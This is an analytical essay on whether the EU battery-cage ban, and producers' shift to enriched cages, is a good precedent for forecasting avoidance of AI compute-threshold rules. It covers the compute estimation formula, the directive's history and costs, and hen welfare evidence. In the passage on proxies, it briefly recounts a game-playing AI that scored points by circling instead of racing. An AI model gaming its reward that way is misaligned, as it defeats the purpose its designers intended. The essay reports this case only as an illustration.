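# The EU battery-cage ban as a precedent for threshold rules on AI

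## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A battery cage is a barren wire cage for laying hens. In 1999 the European Union decided to ban it from 2012, and many egg producers moved their birds into a larger cage that EU law still permits. Some critics say the industry got around the ban, and some people who work on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) predict from this example that AI companies will get around any law that applies only to models of a certain size or with a certain name.

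When a legislature tries to prevent a harm with a rule based on a named type of product or a numerical threshold, manufacturers may respond by changing the product slightly. The general question is whether the changed product escapes the rule while the harm continues. A narrower question is whether the hen case can be used to predict what AI developers would do. That depends on what the egg producers did, how much the new cage differed from the old one, and whether software resembles a cage in the ways that matter under such a rule.

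### The cages

EU law calls the battery cage an "unenriched cage". It has only a sloping mesh floor, food and water. Compassion in Food Business' *The barren battery cage* notes that the old EU minimum space per hen, 550 cm², is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper. The enriched cage (also called a "furnished" or "colony" cage) adds a nest, litter and perches, and allows each hen at least 750 cm². Defra, the British government department for farming, says each enriched cage usually holds 40 to 80 birds. Cage-free systems include barns, aviaries, and free-range and organic farms.

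RSPCA Assured, which runs a British animal-welfare label, accepts that the enriched cage is an improvement but calls the difference "negligible", since each hen used to have the area of a sheet of A4 and now has that plus a postcard. Much of the analogy with AI threshold rules depends on whether that judgement is right.

### Training compute, and how to need less of it

The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer runs text through the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car has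 travelled. Chip speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

For most large language models a simple approximation will do, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it in an annex:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, explain the six. Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find the corrections costs about twice as much again, so four more. (In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.) The European Commission works through the case of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

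6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The best-known line in the EU's AI Act stands at 10^25 FLOP, about 130 times higher.

The approximation is fairly accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The other method, which uses the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, agrees less closely. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a developer whose model is close to a legal threshold may not know which side of it the model is on.

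Training compute is also something a developer can economise on, and three techniques come up constantly in arguments about thresholds.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised body of data. The result is a derivative model, one made by copying or modifying another. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, say that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original run. But Erben and colleagues report that training after the main run took roughly 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built to reason at length. A small amount of extra compute can also have a large effect. They cite a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a standard mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute.

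Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos collect examples in which the student needed far less compute than a model trained from scratch. In one comparison, the best distilled models reached the same performance with 60% less. A count of training compute that starts with the student leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

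Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after training. A developer can increase it by having the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can typically substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts all three techniques among the reasons training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

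Developers would use these methods even if no law mentioned compute, because they save money or improve the product. It will therefore be hard to tell later why a developer used them.

### Three kinds of rule

A category ban forbids anything of a named or described type. A threshold rule applies once a measured quantity passes a set number. An open standard ("give each hen adequate space") states a general aim and leaves an inspector or a court to decide whether a particular case meets it.

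*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), gives everyday examples of each term. "No vehicles in the park", an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, is a category ban. "Speed Limit 55" is a threshold rule. It stands in for the open standard "drive safely".

Actual laws mix different kinds of rule. *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999), the EU law on laying hens, prohibits one type of cage, specifies floor space in square centimetres, and requires "appropriate perches".

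Thresholds also serve different purposes. The 750 cm² in the hen directive is a minimum, and a farmer whose enriched cages fall short of it is breaking the law. The compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* surveys are duty triggers, meaning that a developer above them may proceed if it meets obligations such as testing or reporting. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends this use, as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Staying below such a threshold saves a developer the cost of those duties, which may be large or small, whereas a farmer with a forbidden cage has to replace it.

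### Five kinds of response

Faced with any of these rules, a company can do roughly five things.

1. Leave the market. The farmer gives up hens; the developer withholds its model from the country concerned.
2. Take a permitted substitute, an alternative that the rule itself expressly allows.
3. Redesign the product until it sits just on the favourable side of the line. For a duty trigger on compute, that means just below.
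4. Re-describe it: change what the product is called or said to be for, with little or no change to the product.
5. Break the rule and count on weak enforcement.

Evasion means breaking a rule, while avoidance means following its wording but defeating its purpose. Re-description, where it works, is nearly always avoidance. Redesign is harder to classify. A carmaker that rebuilds an engine to meet an emissions limit has done what the limit was for. An AI model redesigned to stay under a compute limit does the same only if it is also less dangerous, which the FLOP count alone cannot establish. It is odd to call it avoidance when someone uses a substitute that the law permits, though one can think the legislature should not have permitted it.

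### Why rules use proxies

The number of floating-point operations is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what a legislature actually cares about. LawAI calls it "governance misspecification" when a legal rule relies on a proxy and the proxy fails.

The term comes from AI research. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which were easier to measure than its place in the race. The program collected more points by circling in one spot and hitting other boats than it could by finishing the course. According to LawAI, laws go wrong in a similar way. If the purpose of a "no vehicles in the park" rule is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. The same rule is underinclusive if its purpose is to stop loud music, since most loudspeakers are not in vehicles.

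Legislators accept some of this because the alternatives are worse. Drivers and police can both read a speedometer, but they could disagree about whether someone was driving "safely". The case for a proxy is stronger with AI, because nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists. Its developer can estimate training compute in advance, and outsiders may be able to check the figure afterwards. Compute correlates closely with a model's error in predicting text and more loosely with its practical abilities. Erben and colleagues call it the best proxy available before a model's release, but they would use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer attention.

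Two of LawAI's historical cases show different ways a proxy can fail. In the first, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union deliberately designed a missile around that definition. The missile entered an orbital path but came down before completing one circuit, so on the accepted reading it had never been in orbit.

The other case is American export control on supercomputers. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second, and set the threshold at 195 in 1991. As ordinary computers got faster, officials raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994 and kept raising it, including three times in 2000, when it reached 85,000. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the government kept using this measure until 2006. The rule became outdated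 mostly because the technology improved, and this would have happened even if every computer maker had wanted to follow the rule's intent.

LawAI expects compute thresholds to decay too, as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. It recommends frequent review, fast amendment and a statement of purpose in the text of the law. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is more critical of replacing one worn-out measure with another, which it argues treats each failure as a local technical fault. Decay and avoidance can look alike from outside, which matters for the hen analogy because a compute threshold could become useless even if no developer had tried to get round it.

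### Why a sharp line invites bunching

Suppose crossing a compute threshold costs a developer €5 million in tests and paperwork, an invented figure. A developer planning a run 5% above the threshold will weigh the extra compute against the €5 million, and may well shrink the run. One planning a run ten times above the threshold won't consider it. If many developers reason this way, there will be a cluster of models just under the threshold and few just above it, a pattern called bunching. Heavier duties should widen the range above the threshold where models are scarce. Bunching doesn't arise under an open standard, because there is no number to stay below.

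Erben and colleagues write that thresholds create "selective pressure" towards techniques that use less compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objects that developers then have a reason to keep their models under the threshold "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

Bunching is easier to predict than to detect. Few companies train models near the highest thresholds, so a cluster might contain only three models, and with measurements that differ by a factor of 1.4, it may be unclear whether those three belong in it. With hens, bunching would also be easy to misread. Farmers who provide the legal minimum are obeying the law, so if most enriched cages offered exactly 750 cm² per hen, that would be bunching in the strict sense, but it would mostly show that space costs money.

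### What would count as evidence

The hen case would support the forecast about AI if egg producers had designed or renamed a cage so that the ban's wording did not cover it, contrary to what the legislators intended, and if the hens had gained little from the change. Evidence that the legislators chose the enriched cage themselves, or that hens live noticeably better in it, would weaken that support.

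For the forecast to hold for AI, there must be models just below legal thresholds that were released after the thresholds were set and are about as capable as models above them. The best test would be a change in a threshold. If the cluster of models just below it moved too, ordinary cost-saving could hardly be the explanation. Company documents that give the threshold as a reason for a design choice would be nearly as strong evidence, as would a product that changed only its name or stated purpose when a law came in.

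If developers openly crossed a threshold and accepted the duties, that would be evidence against the forecast, at least for thresholds that trigger duties as heavy as today's. The forecast would also be weaker if regulators redrew a threshold within months, because escaping the rule so briefly may not justify a redesign. Low compute by itself is evidence of very little, since a model small enough to run on a phone would be far below 10^25 FLOP even without the AI Act.

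## The EU battery-cage ban and what egg producers did

The 1999 ban allowed a larger cage, which many egg producers bought. They did not need a loophole, because the law covers that cage in a separate chapter that specifies its measurements.

### What the directive permits

The rules the Council of the European Union adopted cover farms with at least 350 laying hens. They are divided into separate chapters for cage-free systems (Chapter I), battery cages (Chapter II) and enriched cages (Chapter III).

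Only Chapter II has an end date. From 1 January 2003, farmers had to give each hen in a battery cage at least 550 cm², and from the same day nobody could build such a cage or bring one into use for the first time. From 1 January 2012, keeping hens in battery cages became illegal. (Mayotte, a French island in the Indian Ocean, later got until the end of 2017, on condition that farmers there sold the eggs only locally.)

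Chapter III lets farmers use enriched cages indefinitely. Each hen must have 750 cm², of which 600 cm² must be "usable", meaning at least 30 cm wide, close to level, and with 45 cm of headroom. The nest does not count towards the usable part. Each hen also gets 15 cm of perch and 12 cm of feed trough, 2 cm more than in a battery cage. No cage may be smaller than 2,000 cm² in total.

A battery cage needed to be only 40 cm high over most of its area. Under Chapter III's headroom rule, a cage built to that minimum had no usable area, however few hens it held, so its owner couldn't turn it into an enriched cage just by removing two birds and adding a nest box.

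Other parts of Chapter III are looser. The directive requires enriched cages to have a nest, but gives no size, and litter "such that pecking and scratching are possible", but gives no area. In a barn, by contrast, the farmer must provide 250 cm² of litter for each hen and cover at least a third of the ground with it. A producer could meet both cage requirements with very little, and it might be fair to call the barest cages "avoidance", but that criticism would apply to how the producer fitted out an enriched cage, not to the decision to buy one.

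A farmer who moved hens from an unenriched cage (Chapter II of the directive) to an enriched cage (Chapter III) did not evade the law, because the directive permitted enriched cages. Whether the move was avoidance depends on the law's purpose, and the best evidence of that purpose is how the enriched cage came to be included in the text.

### How the enriched cage got into the law

The Commission drafts EU laws, and national ministers, meeting as the Council, pass them. The elected Parliament gave its opinion on the hen directive before the ministers voted.

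A 1986 law had set the minimum cage space at 450 cm² per hen and required the Commission to report on hen welfare by 1993. The Commission's veterinary scientists delivered a report in 1992, but the Commission did nothing with it. In 1995 it asked for an update, which the scientists adopted in October 1996.

The European Commission's *On the protection of laying hens kept in various systems of rearing* (1998) summarises the scientists' findings. A hen standing normally takes up between 428 and 592 cm², depending on her weight, so the legal minimum was too small for some birds to stand in normally. In experiments, hens worked to enlarge their space up to at least 775 cm². But extra space alone was not enough, because hens in a barren cage can become more aggressive when they have more room. The scientists concluded that the battery cage had "inherent severe disadvantages" for welfare.

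The scientists were also worried about barns and free range. Hens in large groups peck at each other, sometimes fatally, and farmers limit the damage by trimming their beaks, which is painful. An enriched cage still kept hens in small groups and away from their droppings, but gave them somewhere to nest and perch. The scientists thought it promising for both welfare and production, so official scientific advice included the idea of a better cage nearly three years before the ban.

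The Commission's own proposal, of March 1998, was weaker. The Commission accepted that hens in battery cages fared badly but thought it too early for a ban, since the alternatives had problems too. Its draft required nests, perches and litter in every system, but let national governments exempt battery cages from the nest and litter requirements if each hen had 800 cm² and the cage was 50 cm high. A nearly barren cage would have stayed legal, subject to a later review, with slightly more floor per hen than an enriched cage must have today.

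The draft's definitions were also odd. It defined a "battery cage" as "any enclosed space intended for laying hens", which taken literally includes a barn, and an "enriched cage" as a battery cage with litter, perches and a nest box. If ministers had kept those definitions and simply banned battery cages, they would have banned enriched cages too.

Sweden had meanwhile started to use enriched cages commercially, and in late 1998 several ministers and Commission officials went to see them. Germany chaired the Council in the first half of 1999, and in January it put forward a new draft that did not use the words "battery" or "enriched". The draft required every cage to have a nest, which would have ruled out battery cages because they had none. Cages also needed an area for pecking and scratching "with or without litter", and 550 cm² per hen, or 800 cm² in cages for fewer than eight birds.

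Later that month the Parliament debated the Commission's older version, though most members knew of the German one. Members voted 58% to 38% to replace the exemption with a ban on battery cages. They kept the passage listing enriched cages as an acceptable system.

The Council vote looked doubtful for most of the spring. Countries' votes were weighted mainly by population, and a directive needed 62 of the 87, so countries with a total of 26 votes could block it. France, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain seemed the most likely opponents, and they had 38. An Italian campaigner, Adolfo Sansolini, went on hunger strike, and on 20 May Italy announced that it would support the ban. The other four still had 28 votes, enough to block it, but on 15 June 1999 thirteen of the fifteen governments voted in favour, with 75 votes in total. Spain abstained, and Austria voted against because it wanted a stricter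 law.

Headlines then correctly announced that the EU had banned battery cages, but many people, including people in the egg industry and in welfare groups who had hardly heard of enriched cages, took this to mean all cages. Within weeks the trade press was explaining that cages would be enriched, not banned. The campaign group Compassion in World Farming celebrated a "huge victory", and later urged farmers not to install enriched cages. The story that the industry got around the ban may well have started in this confusion, since anyone who believed that the EU had abolished cages in 1999, and then saw hens in new cages in 2012, would naturally suspect a trick.

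The industry's reaction suggests it did not think it had secured a loophole. British egg producers met on the day of the vote and heard the details in "stunned silence". In September the International Egg Commission, a trade body with members in 33 countries, resolved to raise $1 million to get the ban overturned.

### Did the ban need the enriched cage?

A ban on all cages probably could not have passed in 1999. Sweden had just postponed its own, and several southern governments were reluctant to accept even the enriched cage. Enriched cages would add roughly 10% to the cost of an egg, and most barns and free-range farms would add more.

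The Commission had also estimated how higher costs would affect trade. If 800 cm² per hen raised production costs by 10%, and European grain became a fifth cheaper as planned, European eggs would cost the same as American imports in 2001. If import duties then fell by a third, even 600 cm² per hen would eliminate Europe's price advantage by 2010. The Commission warned that these estimates had large margins of error. Fresh eggs also have a short shelf life, so the main threat was from dried and liquid egg. Still, ministers worried by these estimates were unlikely to vote for anything more expensive than the enriched cage. The enriched cage made a ban affordable, and there is a strong case that without it the battery cage would have survived in some form.

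The objection is that the law locked in another generation of cages. Farmers who had to replace their equipment could buy a new kind, the enriched cage, which took years to pay off and gave them a strong reason to oppose the next reform. Later events partly support this objection. In 1998 the European Commission treated ten years as enough time to write off existing housing. Under the plan the Commission is now preparing, a farmer who bought an enriched cage in 2011 could lawfully use it for 29 years, until 2040.

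How much the lock-in harmed hens depends on what would otherwise have happened. Only Austria voted against the 1999 directive for being too weak, so the alternative was more likely to be something like the 1998 draft, with larger barren cages and no firm date for ending them, than a ban on all cages. Compared with that draft, the enriched cage was a gain for hens, though the size of the gain is a separate question. If the alternative was a ban on all cages, the compromise kept a great many hens in cages for another few decades.

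Ministers could have permitted the enriched cage but given it an end date too. Instead, the directive required the Commission to report on all the housing systems by 2005 with suitable proposals, and the Council to act on those proposals within twelve months. *On the various systems of rearing laying hens* (European Commission, 2008) came out three years late and recommended no change to the directive. The Commission also rejected any delay to the 2012 ban, partly because delay would penalise farmers who had already paid for enriched cages or cage-free housing. That was a good reason to keep to the deadline, but owners of enriched cages can use the same argument against the next ban.

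### What the choice looked like from the farm

A common cage size before the ban was 2,500 cm² of floor. The number of hens such a cage could hold was its floor area divided by the space required per hen, rounded down.

| Space per hen | 2,500 cm² divided by that space | Hens allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 450 cm² (old minimum) | 5.6 | 5 |
| 550 cm² (from 2003) | 4.5 | 4 |
| 750 cm² (enriched cage) | 3.3 | 3 |

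Under the 2003 rule, such a cage could hold one-fifth fewer hens. The last row shows only the effect of the space rule, since many old cages were too low to qualify as enriched. Rounding hardly matters in the large enriched cages that farmers later bought. A cage with 45,000 cm² of floor holds 60 hens at 750 cm² each, while the 1986 law would have allowed 100.

Costs rose much less than that, because floor space is only part of the cost of an egg. The Commission estimated in 1998 that giving each hen 600 cm² instead of the battery cage's 450 cm² would add 5 to 7.5% to the cost of an egg, and 800 cm² would add 10 to 15%. A densely stocked aviary (a barn with several levels) would add about 10%, and a less crowded one about 15%. The Commission expected the cost of enriched cages to fall between that of battery cages and cage-free systems. Free range was always the most expensive system. A comparison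 from the mid-1980s put its costs 50% above those of the battery cage, or 70% if the farmer had to rent the land.

Ten years later, the European Commission put the cost of a battery-cage egg at about 9 cents and gave the extra cost of barn and free-range eggs. For enriched cages, it relied on an industry study's estimate that costs would rise by about 10%.

| System | Approximate cost per egg | Battery cage = 100 |
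|---|---|---|
| Battery cage | 9.0 cents | 100 |
| Enriched cage | 9.9 cents | 110 |
| Barn | 10.3 cents | 114 |
| Free range | 11.6 cents | 129 |

On these figures, a farm that produces 15 million eggs a year, roughly the output of 50,000 hens, would add €135,000 to its annual costs by replacing its battery cages with enriched cages. Replacing them with a barn would add €195,000, which is €60,000 more.

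That doesn't make the enriched cage more profitable. EU labelling rules class eggs from both enriched and battery cages as cage eggs, so the farmer could expect little or no extra money for enriched-cage eggs. Barn eggs have their own label and usually a higher price, and a premium of 0.4 cents per egg over cage eggs would offset the €60,000. The Commission reported that the gross margin per kilogram of eggs was higher in barns than in battery cages, and twice the battery-cage figure in free-range systems, although a farm that converted might produce fewer eggs overall.

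Whether a farmer gave up cages depended a good deal on who bought the eggs. Farmers who sold boxed eggs to supermarkets could recover the cost of a barn, but those who supplied liquid egg to food manufacturers had little reason to leave cages, because processed egg needed no welfare label.

Hardly any egg producers had a commercial reason to install enriched cages before 2012, because they cost more than battery cages and the eggs sold under the same label.

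### Delay, lawbreaking and the move out of cages

Most producers waited. They could still install new battery cages until the end of 2002, and some seem to have done so until then, since a cage bought that December could be used legally for nine years. Some chose models that they could later convert into enriched cages, which Big Dutchman, the largest European manufacturer, was selling. Others bought ordinary battery cages and took the risk that the ban would really take effect in 2012. This was legal, and it resembles bunching, with purchases made just before a date instead of products made just under a size threshold.

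Inspectors who visited farms in 2004 found that some countries were struggling to apply the directive. In January 2008, four years before the deadline, the Commission wrote that producers in most countries had made "very little progress" towards either enriched cages or cage-free systems. It promised more inspections.

When the ban took effect on 1 January 2012, thirteen of the 27 member states had not fully complied, including France, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. More than 40 million hens, about one in seven, were still in banned cages, according to estimates at the time. The Commission began legal proceedings against all thirteen states that month. Most finished converting during the proceedings, but the Commission took Italy and Greece to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against both in 2014.

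These farmers evaded the ban in the strict sense, by using old equipment past the deadline rather than through any clever redesign. This is the closest egg producers came to the popular story, and it had nothing to do with the enriched cage. Farmers who had bought enriched cages on time lost out, because they had to compete with eggs that were cheaper to produce.

In the longer run, most of the industry left cages altogether. The cage-free share of the EU's laying hens rose from 3.6% in 1993 to 11.9% in 2003. By 2025, 135.2 million hens, or 34.5% of the flock, were in enriched cages, according to Commission figures in FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). That implies a total of about 392 million hens, with some 257 million outside cages. In 1996 the EU had about 270 million laying hens, almost 93% of them in cages. The two totals cover different sets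 of countries, because the EU grew from 15 members to 27, but the number of caged hens still fell by nearly half.

The directive doesn't fully explain this, because every farmer could have complied by buying enriched cages. Part of the explanation is that shoppers could tell the eggs apart. In EU surveys from 2005 and 2006, 38% of people said they mostly bought free-range eggs and only 16% said they mostly bought cage eggs, even though almost nine-tenths of hens were still caged. Some people no doubt overstated how often they bought free-range eggs, but the mix of eggs in supermarkets also differed from total production. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, 17% of hens were cage-free, but cage-free eggs made up 40% of those sold in shops.

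In the same surveys, 57% of respondents said they would pay more for eggs from better-kept hens, but only 11% said they would pay at least 25% more. Free-range eggs cost over 25% more to produce. The change might have been slow if it had depended on individual shoppers' choices.

Retailers could move faster, since a supermarket that stops stocking cage eggs decides for all its customers at once. By 2008 some retailers and caterers were already selling mostly cage-free eggs. A farmer choosing equipment for 2012 had to guess what those buyers would accept ten or fifteen years later, so an enriched cage must have looked risky. The directive also lets member states set stricter rules, and some did. Germany decided as early as 2001 to end enriched cages.

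The ban probably contributed indirectly to the shift away from cages by reducing how much money they saved. Battery-cage eggs cost 1.3 cents less to produce than barn eggs, but eggs from enriched cages, the cheapest legal option after the ban, cost only about 0.4 cents less. The ban also made every remaining owner of battery cages reinvest at about the same time, just as large customers were losing interest in cage eggs. The totals don't show how much of the shift was due to these effects and how much to retailers, who might have forced it anyway.

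### The second ban

The campaign against the enriched cage began in earnest in 2018, when Compassion in World Farming launched a petition called End the Cage Age. It used an EU procedure, the European Citizens' Initiative, under which the Commission must answer a petition with enough signatures. About 1.4 million people signed, and in June 2021 the Commission said it would propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023. The Commission missed that deadline, and the organisers sued in March 2024.

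On 25 November 2026 the EU court in Luxembourg ruled in their favour. *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'* (Apelblat, 2026) explains that the Commission had a continuing duty to publish a timeline for its intended measures, and had failed to replace the one that expired. The duty lasts only as long as the Commission still intends to act, so the court did not order a ban (The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform*, 2026). The institute worries that the Commission will respond by promising less to future petitioners.

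Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) reports that the Commission promised, in its July 2026 livestock strategy, new rules for laying hens by the end of the year and a gradual end to cages. Under a draft leaked in November, according to FarmingUK, new or refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within one year of the law taking effect, and existing cage farms would have twelve years to convert. If the law took effect in 2028, the last enriched cages would go in 2040. As of early December 2026, the Commission could still change the draft, which it was expected to present formally on 9 December.

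According to the leaked estimates, each egg would cost about 0.3 cents more to produce, including 0.1 cent from a separate plan to end the killing of male chicks. The Commission expects consumers to pay about 0.5% more. The draft would also apply comparable welfare rules to imported poultry products, which the 1999 directive did not do.

The End the Cage Age coalition welcomed the draft but called twelve years "far too long". Olga Kikou, who represents the petition's organisers, told Apelblat that the industry is already nearly two-thirds cage-free. The farms that still use cages may be the hardest to convert, though, if many of them sell to food manufacturers who pay nothing extra for barn eggs. Public money could shorten the wait, and IEEP's *Phasing out cages in the laying hen sector* examines how the EU's farm subsidies for 2028 to 2034 could help pay for the change.

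The draft is stricter than the 1999 directive in one respect. It would let farmers install more of the cages it bans for only one year after it took effect, whereas the directive allowed three and a half years. But the draft still has to pass. If that takes until 2028, farmers could keep installing enriched cages from now until 2029, nearly as long as the directive allowed, and then use them for eleven years.

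The British government has proposed a faster timetable, which is not final either. It would stop new installations of enriched cages in January 2027 and phase out existing ones by January 2032. British egg farmers would have to give up enriched cages up to eight years before their EU competitors, and they are already warning about cheaper imports.

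## What the enriched cage changed for the hens

A permitted substitute serves a rule's purpose if it removes the harm that led legislators to make the rule. Ideally, it also keeps the advantages of what it replaces. Scientists described the harm to hens in a 1996 opinion, which the European Commission summarised. They found that hens in battery cages could not nest, perch, scratch or dust-bathe properly, and that lack of exercise weakened their bones. The birds were also more fearful, and some kept repeating the same movements. But the battery cage had advantages. Hens stood clear of their droppings, so they rarely had internal parasites, and they seldom attacked each other, so farmers had no need to trim their beaks.

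Much of the comparative evidence comes from *Overall strengths and weaknesses of each defined housing system for laying hens*, a report by the EU-funded LayWel project. LayWel pooled records from 1998 to 2005 on almost 1.2 million hens in seven countries and graded each system's risks to welfare, building on a 2005 assessment by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The records came from studies with other aims, and the flocks differed in breed, rearing and beak trimming as well as housing, so raw averages can mislead. LayWel also mostly assessed smaller cages than the ones farmers bought. Of its 96 flocks in enriched cages, 71 lived in groups of up to 15 hens, whereas commercial cages have for many years held 40 to 80.

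EFSA returned to the subject after the End the Cage Age petition. For its report *Welfare of laying hens on farm*, Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research, consulted experts and modelled how much space hens need.

### Nests, perches and litter

The nest is the enriched cage's clearest success. A hen about to lay looks for an enclosed place, and LayWel's researchers considered the lack of one the battery cage's most important flaw for hens. In the best results they collected, hens in enriched cages laid 98% to more than 99% of their eggs in the nest, about the same as in cage-free systems.

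A cage for 60 or 80 hens has one or two nests, usually with a floor of plastic mesh or artificial grass. In the discussion under Grilo's online essay *Consider advocating for furnished cages instead of cage-free aviaries?* (2026), Mia Fernyhough, a welfare specialist who has measured these systems on farms, says the nest is often just a curtained corner and that higher-ranking hens keep others out of it. LayWel's figures are egg counts, so they don't show whether a hen had to wait or fight for her place. But they make it unlikely that many hens in those flocks never got into a nest.

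LayWel found that 80 to 90% of hens in enriched cages perched at night, and 40 to 50% during the day. But most current designs put the perch less than 10 cm above the floor, too low for hens to roost out of reach. According to Fernyhough, hens walking about the cage often disturb those at rest.

The enriched cage does worst at providing litter. A hen dust-bathes by working loose material through her feathers, and she forages by scratching and pecking at the ground. A typical enriched cage has a small mat, often of artificial grass, on which the farmer can scatter some loose material. The rest of the floor is wire, so it is hard to keep any material in the cage. Across four models of small enriched cage, LayWel found that average use of the dust-bathing area ranged from 21 to 81%, but hens in these systems did not complete their dust-baths, and few foraged. Nearly two decades later, Nielsen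 and colleagues reported more "sham" dust-bathing (going through the motions without loose material) in cages, and concluded that only cage-free systems can supply enough litter.

The directive sets no size for either the nest or the litter area, yet the nest works far better. Farmers' interests probably explain part of this. Farmers benefit from clean eggs, and a nest that hens use helps to produce them. Litter needs constant topping up, and buyers don't pay more for eggs from cages with plenty of it.

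### Room to move

The 1996 opinion gives the floor area a hen covers when standing, and Nielsen and colleagues give the area she needs for other activities.

| Activity | Floor area for one hen |
|---|---|
| Standing | 428–592 cm² |
| Stretching wings and legs | about 1,000 cm² |
| Preening or dust-bathing | about 1,100 cm² |
| Flapping wings | up to 3,300 cm² |

An enriched cage has 600 cm² of usable floor per hen, which is enough for all the hens to stand but not to stretch at the same time. Hens don't all stretch at once, though, so in a large cage they can use each other's space. A cage for 60 hens has 36,000 cm² of usable floor. If 58 hens stood still and took up 500 cm² each, the remaining 7,000 cm² would in principle be enough for the other two to flap their wings.

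In practice, the free floor space is scattered between the birds, and the ceiling is too low for them to flap their wings freely. A flapping hen reaches a height of about 49.5 cm, but the law requires only 45 cm of headroom. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that most current cages physically limit both flapping and stretching.

A bigger cage lets a hen walk further. The 60-hen cage has 4.5 m² of floor in total, but hens in commercial single-tier barns range over about 80 m² on average, and Nielsen and colleagues recommend at least that much for any group of more than 30. They also recommend no more than four hens per square metre, which gives each hen 2,500 cm², over three times the enriched cage's allowance. Many cage-free farms would also exceed that density limit, since a barn with nine hens per square metre gives each about 1,100 cm².

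Moving more strengthens hens' bones. LayWel found that bones were significantly stronger in enriched cages than in battery cages, so the enriched cage reduced one of the faults on the 1996 list. Perches contribute to this improvement, but damage to the keel, the ridge of the breastbone, is more common in hens that use them. LayWel's researchers did not know whether a deformed keel hurts.

Fractures are a serious problem in cage-free systems, where hens crash into perches and other equipment. Studies from 2004 and 2006 that LayWel cites found broken bones in about half of cage-free hens. LayWel lacked the data to say whether keel deformities were rarer in enriched cages. Nielsen and colleagues rank bone damage as a major problem in every system, partly because laying so many eggs puts heavy demands on a hen's body.

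### Deaths and pecking

For years, surveys tended to find that fewer hens died in enriched cages than in cage-free flocks. *Implications for Welfare, Productivity and Sustainability of the Variation in Reported Levels* reports that among 1,486 British flocks in 2009, an average of 9.5% of free-range hens died by the end of the laying period, significantly more than in cages. It also cites New Zealand figures of 2.9% for enriched cages and 6.3% for free range. Beak trimming, which reduces deaths from pecking, complicates such comparisons. But Norway forbids it in all systems, and *Flock Factors Correlated with Elevated Mortality in Non-Beak Trimmed Aviary-Housed Layers* reports that Norwegian farms in 2019 still lost fewer hens in enriched cages (1.96%) than in aviaries (3.44%).

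Some results were also far worse than the averages. In LayWel's well-replicated studies of single-tier barns, mortality ranged from 1.1% to 36.8%. Feather pecking and cannibalism caused about a third of all deaths in LayWel's database, and the researchers thought the risk might be high in any system with groups larger than 10 to 15 hens. The enriched cages now in commercial use hold larger groups than that, although early British results from cages of 40 and 60 hens suggested that good design and management could keep deaths low.

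*Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* (Schuck-Paim, Negro-Calduch and Alonso, 2021) provides the best evidence that the mortality gap between caged and cage-free hens has narrowed. It combines data on 6,040 commercial flocks, with 176 million hens in 16 countries, and compares the share of hens that had died by 60 weeks of age. Mortality in battery cages stayed roughly level after 2000, while in indoor cage-free systems it fell by 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points a year as farmers gained experience. In the most recent data, average mortality was between 3 and 5% in every system, with no statistically significant difference.

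This doesn't prove that mortality is now equal across the systems. The last comparison used only five data sources per system, too few to rule out a modest gap, and farmers may miss some dead birds in a crowded aviary. But brown hens are more common in cage-free systems and may die more often wherever they live, which would make those systems look worse than they are. Schuck-Paim and colleagues argue convincingly that high mortality in cage-free systems was largely due to inexperience. The enriched cage probably keeps a small advantage, mainly because serious problems are less likely in one.

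Lower mortality is a fair argument for enriched cages over barns, but it is weak evidence that the 1999 ban achieved its purpose, because battery cages generally had low mortality too. Keeping that advantage was worth something, but the ban targeted other harms.

### Two verdicts, and an attempt at a single number

LayWel concluded that every system except the battery cage could provide satisfactory welfare, though many farms did not achieve it. It rejected the battery cage mainly because the cage restricted every hen's behaviour throughout her laying life, whereas most other problems affected some hens some of the time.

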